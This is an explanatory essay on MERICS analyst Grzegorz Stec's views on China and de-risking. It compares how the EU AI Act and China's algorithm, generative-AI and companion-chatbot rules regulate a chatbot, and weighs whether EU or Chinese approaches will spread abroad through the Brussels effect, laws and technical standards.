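# Grzegorz Stec, the EU AI Act and China's approach to AI governance

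## Who Grzegorz Stec is and what Stec has said about AI regulation

Grzegorz Stec is an analyst of EU–China relations and heads the Brussels office of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, set up the institute in 2013 to strengthen knowledge and debate about China in Germany and Europe. In its entry in di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), an EU-funded volume of papers by European and Chinese experts, MERICS describes itself as the largest European institute working only on contemporary China, with about 20 full-time researchers.

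Grzegorz Stec's staff page at the institute MERICS lists his subjects as China's stance towards Europe and the EU's pursuit of a cohesive China policy. He also follows China's relations with individual member states, especially in Central and Eastern Europe, its foreign policy, and its "hybrid interference", which includes disinformation and other pressure short of open conflict. The page does not list AI regulation among his subjects. Before joining MERICS, Stec founded EU-China Hub, a non-profit platform in Brussels, and co-founded a consultancy in Beijing that studied the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. He has master's degrees in Chinese studies from Oxford and Peking University and three bachelor's degrees from the Jagiellonian University in Krakow. In 2023 the news outlet POLITICO included him in its Power 40, a ranking of influential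 people in Brussels policy.

Much of this work concerns whether European governments can maintain a common position on China. In *De-risking Macron's China Policy Debacle*, an article for the magazine The Wire China, Stec asked whether the EU is as disunited on China as it seems. He and his colleague Helena Legarda led the Europe-China Resilience Audit, which MERICS launched with a database of 98 indicators of how well European countries can manage the risks of dealing with China. The update, MERICS's *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China* (2026), covers eleven countries with 52 indicators. These country profiles treat technology as a form of exposure to China. For example, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, accounted for roughly 67 percent of Czechia's 5G infrastructure in 2024, the highest share among the countries compared.

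### The AI Act, China's rules and de-risking

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Lawyers call such a law horizontal because it covers all uses of a technology. In *Comparative Analysis of AI Development Strategies*, Sajduk and Dziwisz (2024) describe the Act as risk-based, with requirements matched to four levels of risk and an emphasis on human rights, ethics and transparency. They describe China's approach as vertical, meaning that separate rules govern separate applications, and as heavily influenced by national security concerns. China has measures on algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis" (using software to make or alter images, sound and text, including deepfakes). Government agencies write most of these rules. Tom Abram of the French Foundation for Strategic Research explains in *Why we should cooperate with China on AI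 regulation* (2026), an interview with the Stockholm institute ISDP, that the central agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, alongside the science ministry and the national standards body.

De-risking, a different branch of policy, is the EU's effort since 2023 to reduce dangerous dependence on China without ending economic ties. Europeans disagree about how far it should go. Stec ran an "opinion pool", a collection of short expert answers, on the question. MERICS (2024) introduced it by pointing to the discrepancies between the European Commission and the member states. Many governments agreed on the challenges China posed but resumed dealings with Beijing in very different ways after the pandemic.

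The EU's de-risking policy covered AI early. In October 2023 the Commission chose AI, advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology from its list of ten critical technologies for a risk assessment. Francesca Ghiretti, then a colleague of Stec's, reported the choice in MERICS's newsletter, *Europe China 360°* (2023). The EU therefore handles AI under two policies that are easy to confuse. The AI Act deals with what an AI system might do to people in Europe, whoever built it, while de-risking deals with what Europe could lose through its technological ties with one country. Nearly everything Stec has written relates to de-risking.

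### One direct remark

Stec is not known to have published a comparison of the AI Act with China's AI rules. His firmest statement on regulating AI is two sentences in a comment for MERICS, *Resilient engagement playbook*. The comment is undated but is from about November 2025, since Stec treats the postponement of the German foreign minister's October 2025 trip to China as past and President Macron's early December visit as still to come.

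He argues there that European governments should keep talking to a more confrontational Beijing. One reason he gives is that talks help manage crises, as when talks on rare earths helped soften the shock of China's export restrictions. Another is that China remains "a key actor in addressing global challenges", among which he lists climate change, "regulating emerging technologies like artificial intelligence", reform of the international order, and global health. He adds that China "oftentimes is not a constructive partner for the EU", but that its role still affects fundamental European interests and engagement can help Europe navigate this.

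Stec is explaining why China cannot be left out. He does not say whether its rules are good, bad or worth copying. His warning about an unconstructive partner covers all four challenges together, and he gives no example from AI, so it doesn't show that he thinks China has been obstructive on AI in particular. A few lines later, he writes that the future of industrial development and innovation will also be shaped in Beijing, and that chances for "learning" (his quotation marks) should keep European leaders engaged. He does not connect this learning to AI law in the passage.

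Stec mentions AI once more in the comment, in a survey of what European governments have agreed with China. France had produced the most joint statements, and Stec lists one from May 2024 on AI governance, "based on the principle of AI for the common good". He does not judge it, and his examples of disappointment come from other fields. Italy joined the Belt and Road Initiative under a broad, vaguely worded memorandum and halted its renewal in December 2023 after underwhelming progress. In 2021 the EU and China agreed to protect 100 of each other's regional food and drink names against imitation. That agreement was narrow and technical, but its implementation has still lagged because Chinese legislation makes it hard to bring such cases to court. If such a specific agreement can stall, rather little can be expected from a statement of principle about AI. Stec's advice that engagement be "Safe,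 Smart, Selective" is based on experience of this kind.

The French example had no obvious results. When Macron visited Beijing in December 2025, France and China issued four joint statements, none devoted to AI. The diplomatic tracker in the January 2026 issue of MERICS's *Europe China 360°* lists their topics as global governance, Ukraine and Palestine, climate and environment, and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

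Stec's record on AI regulation is thin partly because other analysts at MERICS cover the subject. The institute's *Digital China* topic page lists Rebecca Arcesati as its expert on technology, digital policy and artificial intelligence, and Wendy Chang as an expert on China's technology companies and emerging technologies, including AI. Arcesati wrote the paper in di Carlo's volume on EU-China cooperation over frontier AI (the most capable models). A "MERICS view" of Chinese AI rules is more likely to come from Arcesati or Chang than from Stec.

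### Reading Beijing through its experts

Stec's distinctive contribution is a way of interpreting China, and the fullest example concerns trade. In June 2026 EU leaders signalled agreement that Europe must respond to a surge of Chinese exports, which they blame on heavily subsidised factories that can make far more than their markets need. They cited a goods deficit of around €1 billion a day and the loss of roughly 500 manufacturing jobs a day across the EU. The remedies under discussion included "Buy European" clauses, an EU-wide list of high-risk suppliers, limits on dependence on any single supplier, and a way to share the cost if China retaliated against one member state.

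For the 10 July 2026 issue of MERICS's *Europe China 360°*, Stec reviewed over 30 publications and commentaries by Chinese experts, dating from mid-April to early July, and grouped their arguments into four strands.

The experts reject the diagnosis. They attribute China's strong exports to efficient supply chains, economies of scale, fierce domestic competition and the quick adoption of new technology, and say subsidies play no real part. They blame Europe's difficulties on deindustrialisation, offshoring, weak innovation and the cost of energy since the loss of Russian gas. Guo Mingxu of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, wrote that the EU is "unwilling to admit its own decline in competitiveness". Many also object that the daily billion leaves out services, where the EU has a surplus. Stec answers that in 2025 the EU's €21.3 billion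 surplus in services offset about 6 percent of its €360.6 billion deficit in goods. He responds to the argument that cheap Chinese components help European manufacturers by saying that this can be true of some exports, but that China increasingly sells higher-value products that compete directly with European industry.

The experts also claim that restrictions would hurt Europe itself by raising costs for its companies, slowing the green and digital transitions, and inviting retaliation against cars, machinery, luxury goods and farm products. They argue that protection cannot fix low productivity. Stec objects that they often treat protecting the EU's market and investing in its competitiveness as alternatives, when the EU means to do both at the same time.

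The experts also doubt that Europe can keep to a hard line. Ding Chun of Fudan University in Shanghai predicted a policy "strong at the top but weak at the bottom", with leaders agreeing on a direction and governments carrying it out unevenly. Stec reports this without rebutting it. An unsigned item in the January issue of the same newsletter made a similar point, describing EU countries' will and capacity for common measures on China as limited.

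Finally, the experts call for negotiation and dialogue, and Stec criticizes this most sharply. He writes that none of the articles acknowledges that Europeans have raised overcapacity at the highest levels for more than five years while China showed no interest in addressing it. He also writes that the proposals for cooperation tend to lack specifics.

Stec agrees with the Chinese experts that Europe has internal problems and has done too little to make itself competitive. But he sees both Europe's own shortcomings and the distortions of China's economic model as part of the explanation: "It is both." He therefore argues that Europe has to deal with the immediate pressure from China so that measures at home have time to work, and that Beijing, which gains from the status quo, is unlikely to offer meaningful solutions unless it faces sufficient pressure.

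Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The comparison of goods and services is arithmetic on trade figures, and it refutes the point about services. The account of what Chinese experts think is harder to check, because Stec does not say how he chose the texts or how many of them made each argument, only that "many" or "some" did. Inferring the Chinese government's intentions from what scholars write also needs separate justification.

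On 29 January 2026, in *Europe China 360°*, Stec examined how Chinese think tanks and commentators read the rift between Europe and the United States over Washington's wish to incorporate Greenland. He advised EU decision-makers to treat such debates as "an approximation of Beijing's assumptions and likely bargaining posture". This wording is sensible because an approximation can be wrong in places, and a bargaining posture is what one side would like the other to believe.

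Many of the experts he read in January expected the rift to push Europe towards China, though they thought Europe had little room to manoeuvre. Zhang Jian, vice-president of CICIR, judged that the EU "dares not to speak up" even when Washington humiliates it. He Zhigao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought Europe should know by now that sacrificing its interests in China wins it no favour with President Trump. Most of them implied that closer ties would require Europe to loosen or abandon de-risking, which they tend to portray as illogical and harmful to Europe's own competitiveness.

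Stec thought this reading was incomplete. He argued that de-risking follows from the EU's own assessment of China and that many of the concerns behind it are structural, such as the tension between a competition-based economy and a state-guided one. He also thought the experts underestimated how seriously Europeans take the threat from Russia. He expected Beijing to test whether Europe's shock over Greenland would lead to "regulatory and political flexibility", and he warned against trading resilience for short-term calm, for instance by lifting security-related restrictions in exchange for Chinese investment.

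Stec thought the EU and China might be able to cooperate where their interests align, as they had during the first Trump administration, when they worked together to keep the World Trade Organization's appeals body, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement on climate going without the United States. But he thought such initiatives were unlikely to alter disputes over economic models or "approaches to global governance".

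AI governance would seem to fall under that last phrase, and the sentence fits the playbook's picture of a China that matters and is often unhelpful. Still, the January and July analyses are about trade and diplomacy, and Stec discusses AI rules in neither. Even the "regulatory flexibility" he feared in January concerned de-risking and security restrictions, and he did not mention the AI Act. One can reasonably guess from these analyses how he would approach a Chinese proposal on AI: he would read the experts around it for signs of a negotiating position, concede whatever was accurate, and look for what they had left out. But they give no grounds for guessing whether he thinks the AI Act sets its risk levels in the right places or that Chinese review of algorithms protects anyone. His case for pressure in the trade dispute should be applied to AI only with caution, because it depends on the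 claim that China benefits from delay. He has not addressed whether China would benefit from delay in agreeing rules for AI, some of whose dangers it shares with Europe.

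## How the EU and China regulate AI, and to what ends

A company that has trained its own language model can offer it to the public in the EU as an ordinary chatbot without asking any authority for permission, though it has duties from the first day and can face heavy fines later. To offer the same chatbot to the public in mainland China, the company must pass a government review before launch.

### A chatbot in the EU

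The AI Act applies to every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU (Article 2, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The company first has to check that its chatbot does nothing the Act bans. Article 5 prohibits systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways or unfairly score them. In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban also covers systems not meant to produce such material if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards, such as training the model to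 refuse or filtering its output.

Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on what people will use it for. A chatbot for general conversation normally does not, but the same model would if the company sold it for sorting job applicants. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk areas. The provider of a high-risk system needs a risk-management process, a quality-management system and a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market.

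Ordinary chatbots are subject to lighter transparency rules. Users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person (Article 50, quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). The chatbot's output must carry marks that software can detect. Deepfakes need a visible label. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), so does AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

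Because the company trained the model itself, it has further duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to other firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence with the weights public, unless the model is among the most advanced, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Providers of those models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

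Which authority supervises a chatbot depends partly on who built its underlying model. Here one company made both the model and the chatbot, so the Commission's AI Office supervises both, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and banking. If the company had built its chatbot on another firm's model, a national authority would normally supervise the chatbot and the AI Office would supervise the model. The AI Office also supervises any chatbot that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

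The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on models since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the channels for reporting problems to the Commission: a complaint tool open to any person or business, a confidential one for whistleblowers, and another for firms that build on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

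A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to hear the provider first and lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the transparency rules. It rises to 7 percent or €35 million for banned practices, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports.

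The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The duties do not all apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as the Omnibus changed them:

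| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, of the bans and of the duties on models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of output by systems that were on the market before August |
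| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The EU had planned to apply the duties for AI used in hiring, education and credit from August 2026. It postponed them by sixteen months because the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. For now, the provider of a chatbot has more to do under the Act than the provider of a program that ranks job applicants, although the Act treats the ranking program as more dangerous.

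### The same chatbot in China

In China, a company has to work out which of several sets of rules cover its product. Regulators have issued these rules for one application after another since 2022, on top of general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, begins with the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. These cover news feeds, short videos, search rankings and online shops, as well as algorithms that generate content. The deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023, and measures on generative AI services took effect that August.

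All three impose their heaviest duties on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means services that can shape what many people think or bring them to act together. A chatbot open to everyone is likely to qualify. The company behind a qualifying service must file its algorithm with the CAC and undergo a security assessment. The deep synthesis rules extend the filing duty to "technical supporters", firms that supply the technology for somebody else's service.

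The filing goes into a central registry, which officials use to collect information such as the sources of training data and possible security risks, according to O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. The security assessment is more demanding. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who found that the assessment for generative AI was stricter than the usual one for online services, required more detail and involved a considerable wait. Zhang calls it a licensing requirement because a company must complete it before launch, and at the time of writing knew of no other country that had one.

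Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. For example, a bank that gives a chatbot only to its own staff does not have to file it under these measures.

The EU and Chinese systems are most alike on labelling. Since September 2025, China's labelling measures have required AI-generated content to carry both a label that users can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The AI Act similarly combines visible labels with machine-readable marks.

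The CAC leads but shares authority with other agencies. It issued the 2022 rules with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. It issued the generative AI measures with six other agencies, including the state planning commission and the ministries of education and science. This mix suggests that the measures serve several purposes, since a planning commission and a police ministry usually have different responsibilities.

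In April 2026, five Chinese agencies published measures on "human-like" interaction services, such as companion chatbots. The measures took effect on 15 July. As translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to public services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional exchanges. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that customer-service bots are not covered. A company can therefore avoid these measures by offering a plain assistant, but if it gives the chatbot a personality and invites users to confide in it, it must carry out safety assessments, meet content requirements and provide special protections for minors and the elderly.

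Two other additions apply to more than companions. In spring 2026, ten agencies issued measures requiring organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up an ethics committee and review the work. Certain projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the CAC has also consulted on draft rules for digital humans.

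All this may make no practical difference to a foreign company. By February 2023, Zhang writes, the Chinese authorities had barred Tencent and Ant Group from building ChatGPT into their platforms and told them to make sure no app in their ecosystems gave access to it. Later that year, shortly before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

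### What the rules are for

A common explanation of these differences is that the EU wrote its law to protect people's rights, while China wrote its rules to serve state control and industrial policy. Sajduk and Dziwisz draw a similar contrast between the AI Act's emphasis on human rights and the influence of national security on the Chinese rules.

The legal texts offer good evidence for this. Article 1 of the AI Act, quoted in Springlex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), provides for a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". A use of AI can be classed as high-risk because it threatens fundamental rights, and providers of the most advanced models must address such threats among other dangers. Chinese law regulates the content of AI services. The 2022 rules direct providers to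 "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting content, and Article 4 of the generative AI measures requires them to uphold core socialist values.

Regulators acted on such ideas well before they wrote them into AI rules. In April 2018 the authorities had ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for circulating inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which recommended items by popularity and users' tastes without judging their quality or truth. The authorities ordered the company to add human oversight and bring the content into line with socialist values. Zhang, who recounts the case, thinks China moved so early to regulate AI mainly because it feared AI would weaken the state's hold on public discourse.

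More telling than any of these phrases, I would have to say on the evidence of the texts, is the test for filing.

The AI Act imposes more duties as the potential harm to people's safety or rights grows, whereas the Chinese rules add duties when a service can influence public opinion. A program that ranks job applicants inside one company is high-risk in the EU but would probably never need filing in China. China would probably require filing for a general chatbot, which the EU does not class as high-risk.

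Other evidence suggests the contrast is overstated. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan compared the two systems while the AI Act was still a draft and found that neither was purely horizontal or vertical. The EU's single law leaves the precise requirements to standards bodies, regulators and courts, while China uses the same registry for several of its separate rules.

Both systems have become more mixed since then. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law, and China's ethics reviews apply across many kinds of AI. But this comparison is about how the rules are built, and two governments can build similar rules for different reasons. China's patchwork is therefore not a sign of control, nor is the EU's single law a sign of principle.

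The AI Act's aims are a better argument against the simple contrast. Article 1 lists the internal market before rights, and the EU adopted the Omnibus under Article 114 of its treaty, the usual basis for single-market laws. The Act regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates lifts and toys, through standards, conformity assessments, market surveillance and recalls taken from product-safety law.

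Critics think market interests are gaining influence. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, calls the Omnibus deregulation presented as "simplification" and objects that the Commission relied heavily on talks with industry. According to its recitals, the regulation does not lower the level of protection. EDRi's concern about the delay is reasonable, because the postponed duties cover hiring, credit and policing, where AI can do the most damage to a person's rights. But the same regulation also banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, a measure that hardly favours industry.

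The Chinese rules also protect users. The 2022 rules forbid unreasonable price discrimination based on a customer's habits, require a switch that turns personalised recommendations off, and bar platforms from setting overly demanding workloads for delivery drivers. Under the deep synthesis rules, a provider needs a person's consent before it manipulates their face or voice. Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reports that the 2026 companion measures aim to promote the industry's healthy development and to protect national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. Like Article 1 of the AI Act, this list puts economic development before protection. Unlike the Act's statement of purpose, it includes national security and leaves out democracy.

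Similar duties may also work differently in practice. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan observe that some Chinese requirements are so vague that regulators can use them to force almost any change on a company. The European Commission, by contrast, has to give a provider its preliminary findings and may have to defend a fine in court. Zhang draws a similar contrast with China's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, which moved faster than European and American regulators could because courts and slow legislatures constrain them.

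Zhang argues that the generative AI measures and China's local AI laws offer the public little protection. In this account, they matter as signals to companies and investors that the state wants AI to grow, and as a way to coordinate ministries, local governments and firms that supply data and computing power. Zhang doubts that Beijing will regulate strictly, because it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports and the weak economy of 2023 gave it further reasons for leniency, and harms such as discrimination, job losses and breaches of privacy had not yet threatened political stability. In Zhang's view, this leniency gives Chinese firms a short-term advantage but risks letting regulation lag behind the technology until there is an accident.

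If Zhang is right, Chinese law protects people less, and the state restricts its AI companies less, than it appears. The 2026 measures on companion AI, which MLex's *China issues rules for companionship AI with tiered oversight* describes as a "prudent and inclusive" framework, offer some support for this. But they also protect minors and hold providers liable for breaches, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, and they came two years after Zhang wrote. A compulsory review before launch is also hard to reconcile with leniency. Most likely, China has been strict about speech and fairly relaxed about private harms, at least until 2026. The enforcement cases fit this reading. Toutiao was removed from app stores over content, and Zhang's account of 2018 to 2023 includes no comparable penalty for a provider that overcharged or misled its users. Stec's criticism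 of Chinese industrial policy does not settle the matter, since it concerns exports of goods.

Regulators' actions would show more about their aims than further reading of purpose clauses. In China, the most useful evidence would be the CAC's reasons for rejecting or returning filings. If the reasons mostly concern political content, the argument that the rules serve state control becomes stronger. If the CAC often penalises companion services for harming teenagers, or platforms for price discrimination, Zhang's claim about weak protection becomes harder to defend. In the EU, the AI Office's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, too recently for a pattern to show. The duties on hiring, credit and policing, due to apply in December 2027, will be a harder test. Postponing them a second time would suggest that the EU puts the single market ahead of rights when the two conflict.

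## Whether EU rules or Chinese standards will shape AI governance elsewhere

Neither the AI Act nor China's rules apply to products a company sells only in Brazil. But EU law has often changed products and laws far outside Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In its de facto form, a company that must meet EU rules in Europe chooses to meet them everywhere, because running one version of a product costs less than running two. In its de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law.

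The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy acts in California (2018) and Brazil (2020). European leaders hoped to repeat this success. In 2019, Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for a GDPR for AI, as Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) note in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*.

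### Bradford's conditions applied to AI

In Bradford's theory, the Brussels effect depends on five conditions, which *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out. The EU market must be big enough that companies want to be in it. The EU must be able to design and impose its rules. The rules must be strict enough that a company meeting them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too. The target must be "inelastic", meaning regulation does not drive the business away. Finally, the product must be hard to split into a European version and a version for everyone else.

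AI easily meets the market-size condition. The EU's capacity to regulate is less certain. It has hired lawyers and technical experts for the AI Office, but the office may be too small for its work. Late technical standards also helped delay the duties on high-risk systems.

Whether EU or Chinese rules are stricter depends on what is being compared. The Act places heavy requirements on companies that make hiring software, but a company that complies with it must still pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public in China. Almada also points out that the EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so other countries may go further than the EU did.

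The Act does fairly well on inelasticity. A company cannot escape it by moving its offices, because it also covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output. Siegmann and Anderljung expected customers for some AI products to keep buying even if compliance raised the price.

The main disagreement is over whether companies can make separate versions of their products for different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this would be expensive when a rule forces a developer to change something basic early on, because the developer would then have to maintain two sets of technology. Crum thinks it is easy for most AI products. Many phone apps already come in national versions, and a software maker can replace one AI model with another without much disruption.

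Each view fits some of the Act's duties better than others. A developer can easily switch off the label on AI-generated pictures outside Europe, but a copyright policy affects what goes into the model during training, and few companies would pay to train a second model just to avoid the policy.

### The forecast and its critics

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release and while the AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law. They expected the de facto form mainly among high-risk systems, such as medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal tools. By the estimate they used, high-risk systems made up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets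 are more regional. They saw some chance, though a modest one, that companies would label AI content worldwide, because people might come to see removing a label as dishonest.

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected governments to copy parts of the Act. Some would trust the EU to write good rules, and others would want to spare their exporters a second set of requirements. The EU could also promote its model in international negotiations and trade agreements. They thought China was more likely than the United States to borrow from the Act, because China had adopted many EU-inspired laws. But they did not expect China to protect individuals from the state's uses of AI.

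Crum doubts that the EU will set a world standard. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow what seems to work. He bases this on the text of the AI Act, which mostly requires companies to follow procedures and leaves the detailed standards for later, apart from its bans, a registration system and some disclosure duties. The Act also relies on national authorities for high-risk systems and on a central office for general-purpose models. Crum thinks other countries are unlikely to copy this whole arrangement, though they may well copy the bans.

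This is closer to Siegmann and Anderljung's view than it looks, since they also expected only parts of the law to spread. Crum's market argument is also stronger for applications than for the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

Almada and the legal scholar Anca Radu worry about the Act spreading. In Crum's summary, they argue that it tries to protect fundamental rights with the much narrower tools of product-safety law, so countries that copied it would copy a method that fails to protect those rights. This is a real risk for a government that lacks the staff to write its own law. But other countries do not share the EU's limits on legislating about rights, and some may fix this weakness when they borrow from the Act. Almada gives the example of a Brazilian AI bill that took its framework from the AI Act and sought to strengthen the protection of fundamental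 rights.

### What companies and governments have done

The best recent figures on companies come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined what almost 3,000 companies disclose about their use of AI. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act are based outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other non-EU country, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, but it doesn't establish a de facto Brussels effect, because an American company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act there anyway. The same article reports that some US firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services, which supports Crum's view that companies can divide their products.

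The EU's delays have weakened its influence on AI governance elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the duties on high-risk systems to have the strongest effect abroad, but the EU has postponed these until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, companies have little reason to build compliant hiring software for Europe, let alone sell it elsewhere.

South Korea is the most useful test of whether governments copy the Act. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen says the law follows the example of the EU's Act and a similar law in Colorado. But the US Commercial Service, which advises American exporters, calls it "distinct from the more prescriptive EU model" in its guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

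South Korea's AI law has much in common with the EU AI Act. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative or "high-impact" AI. Operators of high-impact systems need risk-management plans, human oversight and records. Large foreign providers without a Korean office may have to appoint a representative in the country.

But South Korea left out much of what makes the EU's law strict. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a paper on a medical AI tool, points out that the Korean act has no category of "unacceptable risk", and so no list of banned uses. Extra safety duties for the most advanced systems start at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, whereas the EU's can reach €35 million or more. Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI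 Basic Act* that lawmakers describe 80 to 90 percent of the act as promoting industry.

South Korea will generally impose no fines for at least the first year, and Lee gives the delays to the EU AI Act as one reason. Korean companies had asked for more time, and in a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups, 98 percent did not feel ready to comply. South Korea used some of the EU's ideas, rejected others and learned from the EU's difficulties, which is close to what Crum predicted.

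Vietnam's case is weaker evidence of EU influence. Its legislature passed an AI law in December 2025 that also grades systems by risk, but this method is common in regulation and does not by itself prove that Vietnam copied the EU. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Vietnam's representative signed the agreement for a new China-led AI organisation on 31 July 2026. Brazil signed it too, although its AI bill draws on the EU's Act. Governments can evidently take legal ideas from the EU while cooperating with China.

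The AI Act may be a bad fit for poorer countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a paper on countries outside the rich West, finds that the EU has influenced AI rules there, but cites critics who point to different social norms and economies and a limited ability to enforce such laws. A government without specialists could copy the Act's articles on high-risk systems and still be unable to check those systems.

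### Technical standards

Technical standards may spread more easily than laws because they turn legal duties such as "robustness" into requirements that engineers can test. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards. If a manufacturer in Korea or Brazil follows them, EU rules will affect how it builds its products, even if its own country has no similar law.

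Ideas from outside can also enter European standards because, as Crum notes, CEN and CENELEC coordinate closely with standards bodies elsewhere. China wants to lead in this field. Ifri's *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, a 2024 brief by John Seaman, describes China as trying to keep control of AI while making its industry more innovative and competitive. Seaman recommends doing international standards work in established forums such as ISO and IEC, the two main global standards organisations, whose members are national bodies.

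China's 2025 action plan on global AI governance proposes a leading role for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok sees this as part of a long effort to give governments more say over technology, and to give less to the companies, researchers and civil-society groups that now help set standards.

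Winning that argument would not be enough to spread Chinese practice, because international standards are generally voluntary. A standard that Chinese engineers drafted would matter mainly where a law or a large buyer required it.

### China's diplomacy and its new AI organisation

In 2023 President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC, a European office that follows standardisation in China, highlights two of its principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: respect for each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and the development of AI as a public good under the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

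Chinese diplomats rarely promote China's own AI law at the UN. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) coded 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave there in 2024 and 2025. When AI came up together with another theme, that theme was development in 40 percent of cases and security in 13 percent. The speeches favoured broad principles over precise legal standards and left out surveillance, data governance and enforcement. The researchers call this vagueness deliberate, but while their coding clearly shows the omissions, it cannot establish the motive.

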